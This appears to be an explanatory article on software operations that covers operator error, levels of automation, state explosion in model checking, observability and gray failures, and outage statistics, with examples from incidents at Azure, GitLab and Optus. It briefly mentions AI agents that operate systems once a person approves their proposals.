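# The limits of human oversight and the pressure to automate software operations

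## What does the operator of a software system do, and what counts as operator error?

An operator is a person who watches, changes and repairs a software system while it is in use. Operators have job titles such as system administrator, network engineer or, at Google and elsewhere, site reliability engineer. Their work differs from programming mainly in that customers are using the system while the operator changes it, and a wrong command can take effect at once.

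Machines already do much of the work of operating software. Companies have begun to give more of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task by taking actions themselves, such as running commands or changing files. Supporters of further automation point out that software has more possible conditions than any person can watch, and that operators make mistakes. The strength of these arguments depends partly on what operators do and on what people mean when they blame a failure on an operator.

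### One change to a live service

Changing a setting is among the most routine things an operator does. In November 2014, engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing business, changed a setting on the company's storage service, and the change took down part of that service in several regions. According to Microsoft Azure's *Final Root Cause Analysis and Improvement Areas*, the engineers had written new code to reduce the processor load on the "front-ends" (the machines that receive customers' requests) for a kind of storage called Tables. They installed the code switched off, with a configuration switch to turn it on.

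An operator's work on such a change runs in a loop: watch, diagnose, decide, act, check the result.

Watching, or monitoring, means following a system's signals to notice when something is wrong. The signals are mostly numbers. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* mentions query counts, error counts and processing times. A system's state is everything it holds at one moment that affects what it does next, such as memory, stored data, settings and messages in transit. The state is far too large for an operator to read in full, so the operator infers the parts that matter from the signals. At Azure, the engineers turned the code on for a small part of the live service and watched it for several weeks.

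In diagnosis, the operator works from signals to an explanation. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes this as a cycle of guessing and testing. The operator lists possible causes, then either checks each one against the system's observed behavior or makes a controlled change and observes the result. Recent changes are worth checking first, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. But the tests can mislead. An operator who turns on detailed logging to investigate a slow service may make it slower, and then cannot tell whether the fault is getting worse or the logging is causing the extra delay.

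The Azure engineers judged their trial favourably because performance had improved and some known customer problems had gone away. They decided to enable the code everywhere, and someone switched it on. Automated alerts reached the engineering team within minutes, because some front-ends had gone into an infinite loop and stopped serving requests.

So the operators had to begin the loop again, under pressure. In an emergency, the order of the steps changes. Google tells its operators to resist the instinct to look for the root cause first, and instead to get the service working as well as they can, for instance by sending traffic away from a broken group of machines. Azure's engineers reversed the change everywhere within 30 minutes of the trouble starting. That saved many front-ends, but those already stuck in the software's loop could not accept any configuration change, including the reversal,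 and had to be restarted.

Many customers' virtual machines (simulated computers rented from Azure) had lost their storage, and an automatic recovery mechanism brought almost all of them back without an operator. The rest either would not start or started but could not be reached, so people had to step in. Such takeovers, in which a person must resume control from automation that has failed or stopped, are a regular part of the operator's job. Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, examined 189 reports of software incidents that involved automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them.

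### Slips, mistakes and departures from procedure

The usual classification of errors comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes his 1990 definition, which counts as an error any occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities misses its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. Carrying out the right plan wrongly is a slip, or a lapse if the person forgets a step, while carrying out the wrong plan as intended is a mistake.

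GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes an operator error at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. The site ran on a primary database server, and a secondary server held a copy in reserve. Heavy load had made the copy fall behind, so the engineers had to empty the secondary and copy everything again. Around 23:30, an engineer ran the command to wipe the data directory on the primary. The engineer noticed and stopped it after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. This was a slip, because the engineer meant to empty the secondary but ran the command on the wrong server.

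The mistake came just before the second wipe, when the engineer misread the copying program's normal behavior as a fault. The engineers had already emptied the secondary once, but the program then seemed to hang and printed nothing useful. The engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left stray files behind and set out to wipe the directory again. The program was in fact waiting silently for the primary to start sending data, but neither GitLab's own instructions nor the program's official documentation made this behavior clear. The second wipe would have been unnecessary even on the right server.

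Reason treats departures from procedure as a separate category, violations, because the person means to break the rule. Azure required engineers to introduce every change in stages, first in a test environment, then in a rehearsal environment with realistic load, then on a small slice of the live service, and then on larger slices chosen so that a fault would hit only one of each pair of regions. The engineer with the storage fix went from the small slice to everything at once, believing that several weeks of trial had made the change low-risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, describes most violations as well-meant attempts to get the job done.

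The HSE warns that a single error may fit more than one category. The Azure engineers had tested the new code on the Table front-ends, but it was enabled on the front-ends of Blob storage, a different service, where it set off the infinite loop. This was a slip if someone meant to choose Tables and picked Blobs, but a mistake if someone thought the tests covered both. It is unclear from Microsoft's account which it was. The category matters because the remedies differ. Training helps prevent mistakes but does little against slips, which happen to well-trained people doing familiar work while thinking about something else. Redesigning the task or the equipment is a more promising remedy for slips. For violations, the HSE suggests first asking whether the rule was workable.

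### The cause, or one contributor among several

The engineer's slip caused the GitLab outage in one sense, because without it the data would not have been deleted. But the site was down for about 18 hours, and some six hours of database changes were permanently lost, for reasons that had nothing to do with that command. The daily backup had been failing because it ran the wrong version of a program, and the mail server rejected the emails warning of the failures. Nobody had turned on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because everyone assumed the other backups were enough, and nobody was responsible for testing them.

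Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argued that disasters in well-defended systems generally arise from a combination of many factors, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Calling one of them "the cause" singles it out from others that were equally necessary, and people usually choose the last human action before the failure. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, gave the idea its best-known form, comparing defences to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices line up. Some holes are "active failures", the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have left behind, sometimes years before. In GitLab's case, the broken backups were a latent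 condition and the wipe was an active failure.

*Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes major outages in which no single component fails. Its first example is a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

On 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia were upgrading 18 firewalls for the Australian telephone company Optus. The first 15 upgrades went well, but on the sixteenth an engineer isolated the firewall without diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, but emergency calls did not, and for almost 14 hours about three quarters of the emergency calls from the affected regions failed. According to RNZ (2025), the official review by Kerry Schott found at least ten mistakes, including incorrect instructions from Optus to Nokia and Nokia's approval of the wrong upgrade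 method. Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure".

The engineer Lorin Hochstein objected, in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), that the procedure was at fault. Nokia had picked a method from 2022 that did not include the diversion, three reviewers had passed it, and the engineer carried it out as written. Some engineers had skipped the meetings meant to assess the work, so Hochstein goes a little far in saying that none of the ten mistakes was a failure to follow a process. But his objection looks right about the central act. In Reason's terms, the choice of method was a mistake, and the engineer who followed it neither slipped nor broke a rule. Schott also found a latent condition. To fix a different problem with emergency calls on one model of phone, Optus had earlier reduced the time an emergency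 call keeps trying to connect from 600 seconds to 10. That setting was the only significant difference Schott found between the way Optus's network handled such calls and the way its competitors' networks did.

One reason to speak of contributors is practical. Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson (2000) point out in *To Err is Human*, a report on medical safety, that blaming an individual leaves the other factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur. But after an outage, almost anything can be made to look like a contributor. Reason conceded in 1990 that the terms of his theory of latent failures were still too vague, and that the theory would fail if investigators could recognise such failures only in hindsight.

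An operator error is an action or omission by an operator that contributes to a failure, whether or not it was the main cause. Isolating the sixteenth firewall was an operator error in this sense, even though the engineer followed the approved method. Calling it one does not imply that anyone was at fault. "Operator error" is much narrower than "human error", which includes errors by designers and managers. In one set of nuclear-plant events that Reason examined, at least 92% of the root causes were human-made, and operators initiated about 8%.

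### Stages and levels of automation

Automating the operator's job can mean different things, depending on which parts of it the machine takes over and how completely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed the scheme that researchers still use, which divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system may be highly automated at one stage and barely at the next, as was the case with the Azure change.

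| Stage | Who did it at Azure in 2014 | What more automation would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machines: health checks and alerts | Software chooses which extra readings to collect |
| Analysing it | Shared: software raised the alarm, engineers worked out what it meant | Software names the recent change as the likely culprit |
| Deciding | Engineers, both to turn the code on and to reverse it | Software chooses to reverse the change |
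| Acting | A configuration tool, on an engineer's command | Software applies the reversal and restarts the stuck machines |

The unevenness caused problems because an engineer made the decision alone, and the tool then applied it across the live service with no check on how far it went.

For the decision stage the three researchers used a scale of ten levels of automation, from none to complete:

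1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
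10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Suppose that Azure's alerts had fed a program that could reverse changes. At level 4, the engineers would have seen a recommendation to undo the last change. At level 5, the program would have undone it once they clicked to approve. At level 6, it would have undone the change after, say, two minutes unless someone stopped it, and at level 7 the engineers would have learned of the fault and the repair together. The engineer's job is different at each level, and Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The "substitution myth" is Nash's name for the contrary belief that a machine can replace a person without changing the rest of the work.

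### Two responses to operator error

One response leaves the decision with people and tries to make their errors rarer or less harmful. Reason divides this into limiting how often dangerous errors occur and, since that will never work completely, building systems that tolerate errors and contain the damage. GitLab's repairs after 2017 included both. The engineers set out to change the command prompt to show more clearly which server they were on, making a slip less likely. They also began taking snapshots of the database every hour instead of once a day, so that the next slip would do less damage. They saw little point in replacing the delete command with a safer one, because that would protect only against misuse of that one command.

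The other response is to give the machine more of the decision. In *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser explain how Google uses AI agents to operate systems that AI has made much more complex. At first, a person approves what the agent proposes, which is roughly level 5 on the scale, and the agents are to gain more autonomy in steps. Software also rates the risk of each proposed action under current conditions, since taking a group of machines out of service may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks.

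Both responses add software, so the amount of automation does not distinguish them. After the 2014 outage, Microsoft built its rule about staged changes into the deployment tool, so engineers could no longer send a standard change everywhere at once. This is a guardrail, a built-in limit on the effects an action can have, whoever takes it. It belongs to the first response because an engineer still decided whether to turn the new code on and whether to turn it off again. If Microsoft had let the tool make those decisions based on the health checks, that would have been the second response.

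## Why can no one monitor the whole state of a running system?

Operators cannot see the whole present state of a large system because it holds too much and changes too fast, and because only a small part of its state ever reaches a screen. People who want more automation often give a different reason, which is that the state space, the set of all states a system could be in, is far too large for anyone to watch. The state space is that large, but its size matters more for checking a system in advance than for watching it run. Recording the present state of 300 on/off settings takes 300 readings, however many other states were possible.

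### Counting states and orders

An on/off setting has two states. Each additional setting doubles the number of possible states, because it can be on or off in every existing combination, so n settings have 2^n states. Ten settings have 1,024, and 300 have about 2 × 10^90. A machine that had checked a trillion of those states every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^29 by now. Just one gigabyte of memory holds eight billion on/off values, and the number of its possible states has about 2.4 billion digits.

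Timing adds to the count. Large systems run many processes (programs, or parts of programs) at the same time, and their steps mix in an order that nobody chooses. Suppose two processes take ten steps each. Each process takes its own steps in a fixed order, so choosing which ten of the twenty places in the line go to the first process determines the whole sequence. The number of ways to choose is

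20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

where 20! means 20 × 19 × 18 and so on down to 1. The top of the fraction counts every ordering of twenty separate steps. Only one in 10! of those orderings has the first process's steps in the right sequence, and only one in 10! of what remains has the second's, so the formula divides by 10! twice. For k processes of n steps each, the number of these interleavings is (kn)! / (n!)^k. A third ten-step process raises it to about 5.6 × 10^12.

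Order can matter with far fewer steps. Suppose two processes each add one to a counter that starts at zero. Each process reads the counter, then writes back that value plus one. The two reads and two writes can interleave in six orders. In two of them, one process finishes before the other starts, and the counter ends at 2. In the other four, both processes read zero, and the counter ends at 1. This is a race condition, a defect that appears only when parallel steps happen in certain orders. A race condition set off the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025. The six orders in the example are not equally likely. If each write follows its read within a microsecond, the two processes will rarely overlap, and testers may run the program thousands of times without seeing the fault.

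### States that never occur and orders that make no difference

The raw counts overstate the difficulty, because most combinations of settings never arise. *Distributed Snapshots*, a 1985 paper by Chandy and Lamport on recording the state of several computers at once, describes two processes that pass a single token back and forth through two channels, one in each direction. The token may be at either process or in either channel. If each of these four places could independently hold a token or not, there would be 16 combinations, but only four can occur because there is always exactly one token. A ring with thirty such places would have about a billion combinations but only thirty reachable states. An engineer still cannot ignore the other combinations, because a defect that duplicated the token would put the system in one of them.

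Many interleavings are also equivalent. In an example from *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (2025), two industrial controllers each start their own program. The final state is the same whichever controller starts first, so checking one path is enough.

How much this helps depends on the program. *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR* (Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives two small programs that mark the extremes. In one, n processes each write the value 1 to the same place in memory, and nothing ever reads it. The writes can happen in n! orders, but the order has no effect, and one grouping method puts them all into a single class. In the other, n processes take turns adding an item to the front of a shared list. Each of the n! orders produces a different list, and neither of the study's two grouping methods reduces the number,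 which is about 2.4 × 10^18 for twenty processes.

### State explosion in model checking

Engineers who try to check every state by machine run into the same growth, which they call "state explosion". They use a model checker, a program that systematically explores everything another program or a model of it could do and looks for a violation of a stated requirement, such as that the counter must end at 2. According to *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2* (2026), which follows one family of these tools, the first realistic state space the tools generated had 74 states and took many hours. The tools soon became much faster, and researchers later spread the work over the memory of several computers, but some state spaces are still too large to generate and store. Adding memory helps little, because doubling it makes room for only one more on/off setting.

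Symbolic model checking uses formulas to describe sets of states instead of listing the states one by one. A short formula can describe an enormous set. For example, "setting 1 is off" describes half of the 2^300 states. Checkers often store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes/no questions whose branches can rejoin. A diagram with about 600 questions can represent all of the roughly 10^90 states in which an even number of the 300 settings are on, because all that matters at each setting is whether the count so far is even or odd. The checker uses one operation on whole diagrams to find every state the system could reach in one more step, and repeats this until it finds no new states.

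The limit is then the size of the diagram rather than the number of states. For some calculations, such as multiplication, the diagram grows exponentially. Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, writes in *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* that checkers can now verify systems with "astronomical numbers of states", but that state explosion is unavoidable in the worst case.

Partial-order reduction cuts down the number of orders a checker has to try. A common version treats two runs as equivalent if swapping neighbouring steps that do not affect each other can turn one into the other, and the checker tries only one run from each class of equivalent runs. The saving can be exponential, but it is hard to know in advance how many classes will be left. *State Space Estimation for DPOR-Based Model Checkers* (Balasubramanian, Khoshechin Jorshari and colleagues, 2025) proves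 that counting them is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do quickly. It also proves that no fast method can guarantee even a very rough estimate unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most theorists doubt this. Typical programs are easier to estimate than the worst case, and the paper's sampling method usually came within 20% of the true number after a few hundred trials, on test programs with up to about a million classes.

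Merging more runs into each class does not always make checking faster. The coarser method that Zhang and colleagues studied groups runs only by which write supplied the value for each read. This leaves fewer classes, but the checker has to do more work to establish that each class can occur. The coarser method was about 16 times as fast as the usual one on one test program, but took about 8 times as long on another.

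Both groups worked with programs whose runs have a maximum length. A cloud service has no such maximum, and it depends on customers' data, other companies' services and settings that operators change every day. Model checkers do help engineers prevent errors, mostly by checking one component or protocol at a time. But a whole live service has too many states for either a person or an AI agent to check exhaustively. The number of states is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to hand a decision to a machine.

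### Recording the state at one moment

Monitoring is easier than model checking in one way, because a monitor has to follow only the run that actually happens, but harder in another. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) points out that a model checker can pick one order for independent steps and skip the others, whereas a monitor cannot control the live system and must handle whatever order occurs.

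Even a single state is difficult to record when it is spread over several machines, because they share no clock and nobody can read them all at the same instant. Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too wide for one photograph, and the several photographs needed cannot all be taken at once. Readings from different moments can combine into a state that the system was never in. Suppose a system has one token, which one process sends to another over a channel. If an observer reads the sender before it sends the token and the channel while the token is in transit, the combined record has two tokens. If the observer reads the channel before the token enters it and the sender after the token has left, the record has none.

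Their solution uses a special message called a marker. One process records its own state, then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else. When another process receives its first marker, it does the same. Each process also records, as messages in transit, any ordinary messages that arrive on a channel after it has recorded its state but before that channel's marker arrives. Together, the saved states and messages form a consistent record of the whole system, made without stopping it.

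The assembled record may still show a state that the system was never in. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have passed through that state on its way from its state at the start of the recording to its state at the end. This is enough to detect a condition that lasts once it starts, such as a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever, but it is little help with a fault that lasts a few milliseconds.

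### What reaches the dashboard

Operators seldom look at anything like a full record. They look at three kinds of signal, which OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting them, defines in its *Observability primer*. A metric is a number summarised over a period, such as an error rate. A log is a timestamped message. A trace is the path of one request through the services that handle it.

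Logs, traces and metrics each capture only part of a system's state, so different states can produce the same record. A log contains only what a programmer chose to write down. A trace follows one request and leaves out the rest of the traffic. A metric loses the individual events. For example, the average response time is 100 milliseconds if a hundred requests take 100 milliseconds each, but also if 99 of them take 50 milliseconds and the last takes just over five seconds. A dashboard that plots the average looks the same in both cases.

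Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable when a display has fewer possible readings than the system has states. A panel of 20 on/off lights can show about a million patterns. If it summarises a system with 300 on/off settings, each pattern stands for about 2 × 10^84 different states on average. Most differences between these states do not matter, and a good display merges states that need the same response. Merging becomes a problem when a healthy state and a failing one produce the same pattern.

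At Microsoft's cloud business this was no rarity. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, reported that most of the incidents they had seen at Azure involved faults that users could feel and the system's own failure detectors did not register. They define a gray failure by that mismatch: at least one user of the system observes that it is unhealthy while the system's monitor observes that it is healthy. Their examples include these:

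| Fault | What the monitor checks | Result of the check | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part of a program that answers requests has hung | A regular "heartbeat" message from another part | Healthy | No answer |
| A network link runs far below its normal speed | Whether the two ends can connect | Connected | A slow application |
| A virtual machine has lost its outside network | Heartbeats that arrive by an internal route | Up | No connection |
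| A switch drops data at random | Whether the switch has stopped | Running | Delays |

In the virtual machine case, nothing repaired the fault until a customer complained. Huang and Li (2024) gave the example of a process with 233 threads (strands of work running in parallel) in *Gray Failure*, a later talk on the same problem. The process can count as alive while some of the work inside it has seriously broken down.

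A partial fault of this kind can do more damage than a complete one. The network sends traffic around a switch that has stopped completely, but it keeps using a switch that loses only some of the data. Suppose a service must contact 20 other machines to answer one request, and each message crosses one of four switches at random. If one switch is faulty, the chance that at least one message crosses it is 1 − (3/4)^20, or 99.7%, so nearly every request is at risk of delay.

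Automatic repair depends on the same projections. In another Azure incident, a data server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigns data to servers. The program kept sending it data, and the server crashed, restarted and received more. Eventually a failure detector took the server out of service for restarting too often, which put more load on the other servers, and they began to fail in the same way.

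### When the outputs are enough

The systems in these cases lack what control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, calls observability. A system is observable if its outputs over some period are enough to work out its state, whatever that state is. The period matters because working out the state may take several readings.

The state of a train moving at a constant speed is its position p and its speed s. A sensor that measures only position reads p now and p + s a second later. Subtracting the first reading from the second gives the speed, so the system is observable. If the sensor measures only speed, it always reads s. A second train travelling at the same speed a kilometre further along the track would produce identical readings, so the readings can never reveal the train's position.

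Similarly, for any linear system with n unknowns, the successive readings have to supply n independent equations. If the state x changes at each step to Ax, and the sensors read Cx, the equations come from stacking the matrices C, CA, CA², ..., CA^(n−1). The system is observable exactly when this stack has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. The speed sensor gives (0, 1) twice, so the rank is only 1 and the system is not observable from speed readings alone.

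Software engineers have borrowed the term "observability" and use it more loosely. In OpenTelemetry's usage, it means being able to ask questions about a system from the outside, including unforeseen ones, without knowing its inner workings. Software can be observable in this sense, with plenty of signals to search, and still fail the stricter test. For example, a program fails it when its heartbeat is normal but its request handler has hung.

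An extra output can distinguish two states that looked the same. For instance, a monitor that sends a real request will detect that the handler has hung. Huang and colleagues recommend adding such signals, including network readings from inside the virtual machine and test messages between servers. They doubt that a cloud provider could ever measure everything its customers experience, because customers use the system in too many ways, and too many test messages would burden a service that is already struggling.

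Most purposes don't require knowing the whole state. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari and Duan, 2022) deals with systems such as power grids, which seldom have enough sensors to recover everything. It presents a method for finding the smallest set of sensors that can recover a chosen part of the state, and for estimating that part as well as a full reconstruction would, with far less sensing and computing. Similarly, the train's speed sensor can't locate the train, but it is all a driver needs to obey a speed limit. The method requires equations that describe how the network behaves, which operators of a large software service don't have, but the same principle applies. Making a test purchase every minute is a good way to check whether customers can buy things, and it requires very little knowledge of the state. It doesn't show whether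 last night's backup worked, so someone has to think to test that separately.

### The time limit

An operator who read one metric every second, without pause, would take about 17 minutes to read 1,000 metrics. Software changes within milliseconds, and a program that changed once per millisecond would go through a million states before the operator returned to the first metric.

Large companies have far more than 1,000. In *10 trillion samples a day*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues describe the monitoring at Databricks, which stores and analyses data for other businesses. Databricks tracks about 5 billion active time series, each following one measurement from one source over time. A person who glanced at one series a second would need 158 years to see them all once.

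Machines can take in far more monitoring data than people can. Adams, Alonso and colleagues (2020) reported in *Monarch* that Google's monitoring system was already taking in terabytes every second. Databricks takes in more than 100 million readings a second, or about 10 trillion a day. But spread over 5 billion series, that is only about one reading per series every 43 seconds, and a lot can happen between readings.

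Databricks also could not keep all its monitoring data both detailed and up to date. The company starts tens of millions of virtual machines a day, and labelling each reading with the machine it came from would create new time series faster than the main monitoring database could handle. So software removes many of the labels as the readings arrive and keeps totals. The totals show that processors in a region are unusually busy, but not which machine crashed or which customer's work is causing the load. The engineers built a second store to answer those questions. It holds 20 billion series in full detail but runs about five minutes behind, so during an outage the engineers have only totals for the most recent minutes.

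### Working through representations of a partly broken system

In a 2019 article in ACM Queue, Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in hospitals and later in software, drew a horizontal line with people above it and the code, the servers and the tools for changing them below it. The line itself consists of screens, keyboards and other devices that represent what is below. Nobody sees or touches anything below the line directly. The GitLab engineer who wiped the wrong database could tell which server it was only from the command prompt.

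Operators therefore know the system only through a mental model that they infer from these representations. In Cook's view, this model can never be both complete and up to date, because the system changes faster than anyone can learn all of it. He cites "Woods' theorem", named after the safety researcher David Woods: as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any one agent's model of it falls rapidly. Despite its name, the theorem is an unproven generalisation from experience. It plausibly applies to machines as well as people, since a monitoring program also relies on signals and some model of what they mean.

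Operators can inspect a running system, but it contains too much material for anyone to follow, and tracing a cause through it is laborious. Cook thought that people who repair software can see further into what they repair than people in any other field, because they can read the source code and query a running process. According to an overview in Communications of the ACM, even normal readings vary a great deal, operators commonly get too many alerts, and the usual displays leave them to work through many steps of inference to get from a reading to the fault behind it. Cook's answer was for several people with different partial models of the system to combine and correct them, though he did not think a group could know the whole state either.

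Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always run partly broken, which would also make their signals hard to interpret. They contain many latent flaws of the kind Reason described, and they keep working because they have spare parts and because people work around the flaws. The flaws change constantly, partly because of attempts to fix them. GitLab's site, for example, ran normally while its daily backups were failing. Those failures came to light because of an accident, and Cook's claim is harder to check for systems that have not failed. Cook states it as a principle and gives no counts.

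If a running system always departs from normal in some way, an operator cannot treat every departure as an emergency. The operator has to recognise which flaws would be dangerous together, which is hard because fifty minor flaws make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Before an accident, the dangerous group is one of thousands, and the system has been running with most of the others for some time. Afterwards, investigators can see which group mattered, so they may conclude that someone should have noticed it.

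## How many failures do operators cause?

Published figures for the share of computer failures that involve human error range from 14% to 92%. The systems in these studies differ, but much of the spread comes from how researchers counted failures, which people they included and how they decided on a cause.

### Counting outages

The best-known figure comes from Tandem Computers, which in the 1980s sold machines with spare modules that took over when a part failed. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed 166 failures that customers reported over seven months, from more than 2,000 of these systems. After excluding early failures of new products and failures of disks without duplicates, Gray attributed 42% of the remaining 107 failures to "administration", 25% to software, 18% to hardware, and 14% to power cuts and other environmental problems.

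Maintenance accounted for 25 percentage points of the 42% that people often quote as the share due to operator error. Gray blamed maintenance for any failure that happened while someone was servicing or expanding the system. In some cases a technician had clearly typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module, but the evidence was usually circumstantial, so some of these failures may have been coincidences. On the other hand, Gray suspected that customers kept quiet about failures their own operators had caused.

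Kuhn (1997), in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network*, had more systematic records, because American telephone companies had to notify their regulator of every outage that affected more than 30,000 customers. Kuhn classified 303 outages from April 1992 to March 1994. He also added up "customer minutes", which are the number of customers affected multiplied by the length of the outage. The share due to the companies' own staff depends on the measure, and on which other causes go into the total:

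| Total | Share due to company staff |
|---|---|
| All outages | 25% |
| All customer minutes | 14% |
| Outages due to staff, hardware or software | 43% |
| Customer minutes due to staff, hardware or software | 60% |

Kuhn gave the narrower totals because the companies could control those three causes. These totals leave out storms, outsiders who cut cables, and overloads, in which customers make more calls than the equipment can handle. Overloads made up 6% of outages but 44% of customer minutes. Kuhn treated them as an accepted trade-off between reliability and cost, so a company's decision to buy less capacity never counts as human error. The reports also listed every customer that an overloaded facility served, including those whose calls went through. That makes the share for overloads too high and the 14% for staff too low.

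Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied several months of failures at three large internet services. Operator error was the leading cause of user-visible failures at two of them. At the third, where staff made fewer day-to-day changes, network problems caused 76% of these failures. Most of the operator errors were wrong settings, and most happened during ordinary maintenance rather than in an emergency. Failures caused by operators often took much longer to repair than others.

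### The 92% in Uptime's survey

The most recent large survey comes from the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports how much 220 respondents thought human error had contributed to their organisations' significant, serious or severe outages over the past three years. Of these respondents, 31% called it a major contributor, 30% a moderate one and 31% a minor one, which together make up the 92%.

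Uptime's survey does not establish its claim that human error contributes to nine out of ten outages. It asked each respondent about all of their organisation's outages together, so one outage involving human error was enough for a yes. If human error contributed to half of all outages, independently of one another, and every organisation had four outages, the share of organisations with at least one outage involving human error would be 1 − (1/2)^4, or 94%.

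Another Uptime survey asked respondents for the primary cause of their latest outage with a real impact. Power was the most common answer, at 45%, and human error was not among the causes listed. Uptime prefers to treat human error as a contributing factor because the root cause is often unclear. For example, if a generator fails to start after botched maintenance, staff usually record a power problem.

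Uptime also asked 199 people to choose up to three common ways human error had led to outages. The most common answer, chosen by 59%, was staff failing to follow procedures, while 36% chose incorrect procedures. Other options included design faults and too few staff, so Uptime's "human error" covers mistakes by managers and designers as well as operators.

Uptime found that software faults had overtaken configuration and change management errors as the most common cause of IT system and software outages. It suggests that risk is moving from operators' errors to the behaviour of the software itself. But the figures were 53% and 51% of 74 respondents, or 39 people against 38, and each could choose up to three causes. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on each figure would be about 11 percentage points. The decline in configuration errors may well be real, since they had led in earlier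 years and their share of network outages also fell by nine points in a year. However, they were still the most common cause of network outages, chosen by 41% of 122 respondents.

### The human element in data breaches

Security statistics cover a much wider group of people. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, which are confirmed cases of someone obtaining data without authorisation. The "human element" was present in 62% of them, compared with 60% a year earlier, a difference within the margin of error. The figure excludes people who meant to do harm. Verizon collects its cases from police forces, insurers, investigators and others, and this edition covers the year to the end of October 2025.

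Most of the human element is not operator error. DomainTools, a security company, gives the components of the previous year's 60%:

- abuse of login details, 32%
- social actions, such as tricking someone with a fake email, 23%
- errors, 14%
- interaction with malicious software, 7%

These add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of them. For example, an email may trick an employee into giving away a password, which the attacker then uses. Security Boulevard's *The Humanity of Data Breaches* (2025) points out that the errors are different because no attacker prompts them. Its examples are a badly configured server and login details left in a public code repository.

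Even the 14% includes many people who do not run systems. In the 2026 data, insiders were involved in 12% of breaches, by accident or on purpose. Of the insiders whose role Verizon knew, 75% were ordinary users and 19% were system administrators. If those proportions hold for the rest, administrators were involved in about 2% of all breaches.

That figure probably understates operator error, because it leaves out most of what administrators fail to do. Attackers most often got in through a vulnerability, a software flaw that gives an intruder access. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the vulnerabilities on an official American list of those known to be under attack, and the median time to a full repair was 43 days. Leaving a known vulnerability open for months is an operator's omission, but it is not included in the four components. It may not be anyone's fault, because the median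 organisation had 16 listed vulnerabilities to repair in 2025, up from 11 the year before, and the staff had other work to do.

### How a failure gets its cause

To produce a single percentage, a researcher has to choose one cause for each failure. Oppenheimer and colleagues chose the first component to fail, and counted the operator as a component. A researcher using this rule could classify GitLab's outage as overload, because heavy load started the trouble, while one who looked for the last human action would classify it as operator error.

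One of the three internet services lost the database in which its staff recorded failures. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half because of a configuration problem, but this seemed unimportant because a second machine also held a copy. One night the disk with the main copy failed, and later that evening an operator who did not know about the failure wiped the second machine. Someone could reasonably have recorded the loss as a disk failure, but Oppenheimer and colleagues counted both the neglected backup and the wipe as operator errors. They called these errors "arguably understandable" and used the case to show how tricky the classification can be.

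A design fault can also be recorded as an operator error. At another of the services, an operator set up a mail server without a program that looked up usernames, not realising that the server needed it. The server then silently discarded messages that users were trying to post to newsgroups. The researchers classed this as an operator error, but the first lesson they drew from it was that software should never silently discard data, which was up to the designers.

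The category a failure is assigned to sometimes depends on luck. Gray found that maintenance was the largest single source of failure, which suggests leaving a working system alone. But another Tandem study found that a high percentage of outages came from known faults that already had a fix. Gray summed up the conflicting advice as "never change it and change it ASAP". If an operator installs the fix and brings the system down, the outage counts as a maintenance failure, but if the operator waits and the known fault strikes first, it counts as a software or hardware failure. Either decision may have been sensible given what the operator knew.

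Departures from procedure are especially easy to find in hindsight. After an outage, investigators compare what people did with what the manual required, but they seldom do this for changes that went well. If engineers skip a step in 60% of failed changes and also in 60% of successful ones, skipping steps does not predict failure. Uptime's 59% figure does not include a comparison with successful changes. It is also not always clear how to classify an outage, as the disagreement over the Optus outage showed.

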